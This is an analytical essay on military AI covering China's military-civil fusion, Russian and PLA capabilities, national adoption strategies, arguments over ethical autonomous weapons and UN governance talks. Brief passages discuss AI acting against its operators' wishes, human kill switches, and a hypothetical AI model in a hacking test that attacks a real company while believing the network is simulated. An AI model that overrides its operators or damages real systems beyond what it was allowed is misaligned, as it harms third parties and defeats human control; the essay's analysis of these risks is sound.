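The party is also wary of the technology companies. At an RSIS workshop summarized in *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong said that Beijing does not want these companies to become influential enough to challenge it, and pointed to its crackdowns on several of them. A government that needs private firms for its most advanced weapons but fears their power will have trouble giving them the freedom that made them inventive.

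Evron concluded that the arms groups kept complete weapons and major systems for themselves and left civilian firms mostly with parts and materials. He thought the greatest benefit of fusion was access to foreign technology, because a civilian company or university can often buy or learn abroad what an arms maker cannot. That access could help a few favored projects, such as aircraft carriers, jet engines and command systems, but he did not expect it to do much for the equipment and maintenance of ordinary units. Fusion also makes foreign technology harder to get, because foreign governments restrict what Chinese technology firms can buy once they suspect that any of them may be supplying the PLA. Since 2022, American export controls have covered the advanced chips that AI needs.

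Kania (2023), a specialist in Chinese military technology, took the reforms more seriously in testimony to a US congressional commission. She thought that lower barriers for new companies and incentives to do defense work could have a real effect. PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024 support her view, since many young private companies won AI contracts. Evron's figures therefore probably understate the role of private firms in military AI today, even if his account of the arms groups still holds.

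### The comparison with Russia

Raska and Bitzinger (2022), in *Chinese and Russian Military Modernization and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, compared China with Russia, where the state also directs innovation from the top. Russia's leaders wanted AI for their armed forces too, and they concentrated research in state-run centers such as ERA, a military technology park. But Russia had a much smaller budget, a less innovative economy and no equivalent of Huawei or Alibaba. It put most of its effort into AI and robots, especially ground vehicles, while China could also afford to work on quantum computing, 5G networks and much else.

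Their spending figures are hard to reconcile. They put Russia's total AI spending at about $12 million in 2017, compared with about $7.4 billion for the US Defense Department alone, but they also report a budget of about $26 billion for Russia's AI and digital-economy programs, so the figures must count different things. Their evidence about industry is more convincing. Moscow had ordered its arms makers to raise the civilian share of their output from just under 17 percent in 2016 to 50 percent by 2030, which is closer to China's factory conversions of the 1980s than to military-civil fusion. Russia had as much state control as China but achieved less because it had fewer civilian companies worth drawing in, so heavy state control can't fully explain China's record.

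Raska and Bitzinger expected China and Russia to cooperate on technology only up to a point, because Russia would dislike being the junior partner. Their article came out in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, Russia has relied heavily on Chinese electronics and other parts for its drones. The war has made Russia the dependent partner they described, though more through trade in components than through the joint research they had in mind.

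### The PLA's AI and its readiness

China's record looks stronger in AI research than in purchase and use. However, outsiders cannot measure how much AI the PLA has in service, because reliable information does not exist, according to Nouwens (2025) in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. A strong civilian AI industry helps the PLA, and the applications outsiders can observe are in areas such as unmanned systems. Chinese military researchers also want AI to help commanders make decisions, but they regard this as a distant goal. They lack trustworthy data and skilled people, and they worry about bias, reliability and political risk.

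The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. It hopes that AI-enabled simulations will give its officers practice and produce data to train a future "command brain". This is a sensible substitute, but a simulated enemy behaves as its designers expect. Officers and software that learn from the same simulation may make the same mistakes.

The PLA is also studying the war in Ukraine. At the RSIS workshop, Yang said Chinese observers were unimpressed by Russia's command system but very interested in Ukrainian drones. He expects China to work on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, electronic warfare, and AI that predicts which supplies units will need. Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University thought AI would strengthen the PLA's hacking and intelligence analysis. The PLA is already successful at hacking, so AI may bring results there sooner than in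 command. But Wilder warned that poor leadership can waste good intelligence, particularly if Xi values loyalty above competence. In January 2026, Xi's purge of the armed forces reached Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the most senior generals.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) find similar weaknesses in *Peace Disease*, a November study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. The services are still learning to fight together, and the PLA could struggle to find and strike targets it has not planned for. AI should help with finding such targets and striking them, so this weakness suggests that it has not yet helped enough. Corruption has led to defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. AI software that plans logistics from false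 records will be wrong about which aircraft can fly.

Jones and colleagues also warn against underrating the PLA. They call China a "formidable" challenge and find that it has improved in almost every area. They focused on weaknesses because most other studies focus on strengths, and they think any military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war between major powers. The PLA's shortage of overseas bases and long-range transport would hurt it far from home, but much less around Taiwan, where it could use its large numbers. Their study contains little about AI, and is better evidence for Evron's view that new technology would leave many of the PLA's readiness problems in place.

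Corruption could even speed up the PLA's adoption of AI. Nouwens suggests that if it persists among senior officers, China's leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass commanders they do not trust. She thinks this would raise the risk of escalation, because it would be hard to understand how the PLA made decisions or what data it used.

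## How are states adopting military AI, and could it act more ethically than soldiers?

Most states that adopt military AI use it to improve the forces they already have, and have agreed on few rules for it. Bitzinger thinks AI could one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. His argument is fairly strong for a machine that follows fixed rules, but much weaker for the AI of 2026, which learns most of its behavior from data.

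### What speeds adoption and what slows it

*The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (Raska and Bitzinger, 2023) collects ten chapters by other specialists, seven of them about particular countries or regions. Bitzinger co-wrote only the introduction, with Raska, so the judgments about each country are the contributors'. Scholarly reviews are hard to find. The publisher prints praise from three specialists, including Elsa Kania, but publishers choose such endorsements, and these contain no criticism.

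In the introduction, Raska and Bitzinger ask how selected armed forces are fitting AI into their modernization plans, what strategic effect military AI will have, and which conditions influence its adoption. Raska had already written about those conditions in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, his paper for a Japanese defense symposium in December 2021.

Raska thinks competition between great powers is the most visible force speeding adoption. For the first time in decades, the United States faces a rival capable of its own AI revolution, so waiting looks dangerous to both sides. Commercial firms also develop much of the technology, which lets countries such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel build specialized systems. Finally, advanced militaries are already experimenting with machines that take over part of a human's work. For example, some air forces have tested software as a "virtual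 backseater" that runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation while the pilot flies.

The obstacles to adopting military AI are mostly practical. A military that wants software to match each target with the best available weapon must connect sensors, radios and command systems across its army, navy and air force. The software has to cope with tactics it has never encountered. Commanders need reasons to trust it when a mistake could kill people, and enemies can feed it false data to make it reach the wrong conclusion. Raska suggests that this deception might disrupt international security even more than AI itself.

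All of Raska's accelerating factors give governments reasons to spend, while his obstacles arise when units try to use what was bought. Spending is therefore likely to grow faster than useful capability. According to an estimate in the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028, which implies growth of about a third each year after 2023. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as AI, and they don't show how much of it works in the field.

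### Different countries, different reasons

In *US Governance of Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Zoe Stanley-Lockman considers whether the United States can gain a competitive advantage from the moral high ground. She regards governance as especially important for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology that affects the whole economy. She warned in an earlier commentary, *Emerging AI governance for international security* (2021), that technologies become harder to control or change as they develop.

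The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in early 2020: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at a Washington think tank, explained in RSIS's *AI Governance in Military Affairs* that officials had deliberately kept the principles broad to cover uses from logistics to combat. She thought they would reassure allies and technology companies, but the office in charge of applying them had no power over other departments' budgets. It also became harder for the Pentagon to claim moral superiority in 2026, when it pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models.

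In *China's Evolving AI Development*, Qi Haotian starts from the view that no technology is politically or morally neutral. New technology changes a country's regulations, industrial networks and shared ideas as well as its machines, and Qi argues that these transitions never run smoothly. China's trouble with military-civil fusion fits that argument, because money and political orders did not remove the interests that kept private firms out.

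Two chapters cover Russia, one by Vadim Kozyulin on its national strategy and one on its armed forces. In *Military AI Developments in Russia*, Bendett (2023) describes how AI moved to the center of Russian military thinking over the previous decade. Public discussion grew faster after the government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 to guide ministries, companies and universities. Strategies and public debate are easy for outsiders to follow but are weak evidence of what Russian units can do.

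The European Union has the opposite problem, with plenty of industry but no single military to direct it. Soare, in *European Military AI*, asks why Europe's regional efforts lag, and mentions low investment and dependence on others. She gave more detail in RSIS's *European Defence and AI* (2021). France was then the only one of the 27 members with a dedicated defense AI strategy. Joint research funding in 2019 had fallen to roughly 31 percent of its 2007 level, even though governments were buying more equipment. They mostly used AI to upgrade programs that were already a decade old, such as France's SCORPION vehicles. Soare worried that 27 national approaches would produce systems that could not work together. By 2025, several joint European projects aimed to put AI into future weapons, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), so the gap she described has probably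 narrowed.

Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi compares Japan and South Korea in the book, as did speakers at RSIS's *AI and Regional Security Workshop* (2026), who emphasized culture, institutions and demography. South Korea is now moving quickly from debating military AI to deploying it. Suon Choi, in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, attributes this to a shrinking supply of recruits, North Korea's nuclear and missile programs, and the planned transfer of wartime command from the United States to Seoul. After the transfer, South Korea would need its own means of watching the enemy and directing the response.

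Japan also has a shrinking population, but Hinata-Yamaguchi, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, warns its planners against letting AI drive their decisions. He thinks new technology could leave dangerous gaps without matching reforms of structure, procedure and infrastructure. Bitzinger made much the same complaint about American forces in the Rumsfeld years. Japan, the United States and China had all done little about ethics by mid-2022, according to a commentary from RSIS (2022).

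Australia put more early effort into ethics. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, report that Australia checks whether every new weapon would be lawful, as Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires. Government scientists had also published a method for finding and managing ethical risks in military AI. But the defense organization had not adopted a binding framework, and the country's eight civilian AI principles were voluntary. Devitt and Copeland wanted officials to build legal and ethical checks into purchasing, while the design can still be changed. In surveys from 2020, Australians trusted research institutions and defense organizations most to use AI and commercial companies least, even though the military's AI increasingly comes from commercial companies.

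### How the subject changed after 2016

Bitzinger's earlier collection, *Emerging Critical Technologies and Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2016), has separate chapters on quiet diesel-electric submarines, cruise missiles, land vehicles and cyber capabilities. AI does not appear in any of the twelve chapter titles. Bitzinger wrote the last chapter, on strategic innovation in the world's arms industry.

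Several contributors doubted that new weapons would change much. Gholz (2016), in *Emerging Technologies’ Potential to Change the Balance of Power in Asia*, argued that the region's balance of power has a good deal of "slack" because geography, the advantages of defense and America's alliances with weaker states make it hard for one country to gain the upper hand through a surprise technology. His argument also applies to AI, except perhaps in cyber operations, where distance and coastlines give little protection.

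The 2016 book is mostly about what particular weapons could do and whether Asian forces could absorb them. The 2023 book is about how governments should organize and restrain a technology that could go into almost any weapon, and four of its ten chapter titles contain the word "governance".

### Bitzinger's case for ethical machines

Bitzinger's short commentary *AI: Could It Be More Ethical than Humans?* (RSIS, 2019) begins with "Skynet", the fictional computer that becomes self-aware and turns on its makers. He calls the fear of such a machine "almost certainly an over-exaggeration" but offers no argument against it. Even without being self-aware, a system can act against its operators' wishes if its training gave it the wrong goal. Bitzinger does conclude from Skynet that armed forces must preserve the ethical limits on soldiers as they hand more decisions to machines.

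Bitzinger's practical case for autonomy starts with drones. A remote pilot needs as much skill as one in a cockpit, gets tired, and depends on satellites or relay aircraft. By March 2009 the US Air Force had lost 70 Predator drones, only four of them to enemy fire. Another 55 were lost to equipment failure, operator error or weather. Bitzinger expects AI to deal with human fatigue and error, but he doesn't break down the 55 losses by cause, so the figure can't show how many aircraft AI would have saved.

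AI could eventually make the decision to attack. Bitzinger objects that the obvious safeguard, a person with a "kill switch", would defeat much of the purpose of using AI. It would bring back the errors from emotion and tiredness that the military wanted to remove.

He then questions whether people deserve the trust this safeguard requires. People excuse their own small offenses, such as running a red light, but also large ones. His examples are the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and President Trump's pardons of soldiers in 2019. He writes that AI is no more ethical than its programmers, but it might follow their rules more rigidly because the rules would be "hard-wired". Engineers could install an algorithmic "moral compass" to look for and avoid ethical dilemmas.

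Bitzinger admits that this would be difficult. People would have to check and readjust what the machine learns, and it would need to tell soldiers from civilians very reliably. Bias could distort its judgments, and an enemy could deceive it. It might even become "too ethical" and never fire, to avoid hurting a civilian.

His objection to the kill switch is too broad. If a person must approve every shot, human fatigue again affects every shot. But a supervisor who can shut down a malfunctioning system need not take part in its ordinary decisions. The Pentagon's principles require this second kind of control. Lamberth explains that "governable" means a deployed system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways.

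Bitzinger could also have pointed out that a human supervisor with the power to intervene is a weak safeguard if the machine supplies all the information and the decision takes seconds. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had very little time to question the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen.

The examples of atrocities are also weaker evidence than they seem. At Abu Ghraib, guards abused prisoners, so a better targeting system would not have helped. At My Lai, soldiers killed hundreds of villagers on their officers' orders. A machine would not have acted out of anger or revenge, but it might have carried out the orders more efficiently. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, resisted the killing by landing between the troops and a group of villagers. An AI with a moral compass would have to refuse criminal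 orders as he did, and officers would have to be unable to turn the compass off.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a more detailed version of this argument a decade earlier, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots would be imperfect but could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot need not protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a robot can wait to find out who is inside. Robots also lack the anger that soldiers may feel after a friend's death.

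Arkin also had better evidence about soldiers. In a US Army survey he cited, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. These attitudes suggest that the problem extends beyond a few notorious units, though they aren't crimes in themselves.

His design puts an "ethical governor" between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It allows the attack only if the mission requires it and no prohibition applies, and it also compares the expected harm to civilians with the target's military value. If any test fails, the weapon does not fire. This is much closer to hard-wiring than Bitzinger's brief description of a moral compass.

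The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem of accountability in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose that attack and may have warned that the system was unpredictable. The commander did not choose it, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

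One answer is to hold the commander responsible for deploying an unpredictable weapon, as with any other reckless act. The Pentagon's principles similarly place responsibility on people. This formally closes the gap in responsibility, but it can be unfair to an operator who could neither foresee the attack nor stop it. The problem is serious for Bitzinger because he complains that armies punish war crimes too lightly, and autonomous weapons could make punishment even harder.

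In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that robots lacked both the sensors and the understanding to tell civilians from combatants. AI has since become far better at interpreting images, so his point about perception is now much weaker. The legal judgment is still hard. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so a farmer with a rifle may be a lawful target, a guard against thieves, or a fighter who has just given up. Telling which requires knowing his intentions and what happened before the camera saw him.

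### Can engineers hard-wire ethics into AI that learns?

Engineers can still write fixed rules around a system that learns from data, but the rules depend on facts that the learned part supplies. Suppose a governor forbids firing at anyone a camera system labels a civilian, and the system labels civilians correctly 99 percent of the time. It will mistake about ten of every 1,000 civilians for fighters, and the rule will not protect those ten even when it works exactly as written.

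Engineers can require the system to be more certain before the weapon fires. That would spare more civilians but also let more real fighters go, and Bitzinger's machine that is too ethical to shoot is the extreme case. People would still have to make the moral choice of how certain the system must be, but they would make it before the battle, when they know less about the situation.

The 99 percent would probably not hold in war either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unexpected escalation and weaker human oversight. It argues that regulators need to base rules on how AI models actually behave. Retraining also complicates Australia's legal reviews, because it can change a weapon's behavior after lawyers have approved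 it.

A system that learns can also misjudge its whole situation. Suppose engineers train an AI model never to damage real computer systems, then test its hacking skills on a network they tell it is simulated. If a setup mistake connects the model to the internet, it may attack a real company while still treating the exercise as harmless.

This could happen even with the model's ethical training intact, because its restraint would depend on recognizing where it was. A weapon that mistakes a crowded street for a cleared battlefield could fail in the same way.

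Soldiers who believe they are in an exercise can also do real damage, so the danger is not unique to machines. But "hard-wired" poorly describes AI that learns from data. Training gives a model strong tendencies, which can fail under pressure or in situations its developers did not expect. Arkin's governor would help most where engineers can state the rule exactly and check the facts independently, as with a ban on firing inside a marked hospital zone.

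### International rules

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States began discussing the subject there in 2014. Since 2023, a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement, which may or may not be binding. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the result.

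Frustrated supporters of a treaty have also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. According to RSIS's *Military AI Governance in 2024*, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on military AI in November 2024. A year later, 156 states in the same committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without the leading military powers would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to control.

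Governments have made somewhat more progress outside treaty talks. The Netherlands and South Korea have led summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Tokyo think tank JIIA, describes as a pragmatic alternative. About 60 countries endorsed a set of principles at the 2024 summit in Seoul, though China did not. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI and nuclear risks in 2025. The Security Council has debated AI in warfare but started no formal process.

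The Geneva group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. States went into that conference without a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The group's task was only to prepare elements of an agreement, so even if it reached consensus on a text, governments would still have to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, and any of them could refuse.
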